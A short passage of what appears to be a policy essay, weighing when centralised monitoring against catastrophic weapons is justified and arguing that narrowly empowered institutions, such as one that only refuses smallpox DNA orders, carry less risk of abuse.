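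The case for central control would be much stronger if someone proved that beginners could make a weapon that no vaccine, filter or other defence could stop. It would also be much stronger if a monitoring system had caught real plots and had gone through a change to a hostile government without anyone using it against that government's opponents. The case would be weaker if such systems kept missing attackers, or if armies began to automate their forces under one person's command.

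An institution with narrower powers needs less justification. One that can only refuse an order for smallpox DNA could inconvenience scientists, but it could not arrest a journalist or cancel an election. The danger grows when a government connects such institutions to each other and to the police, and a legislature could forbid those connections before creating the institutions.
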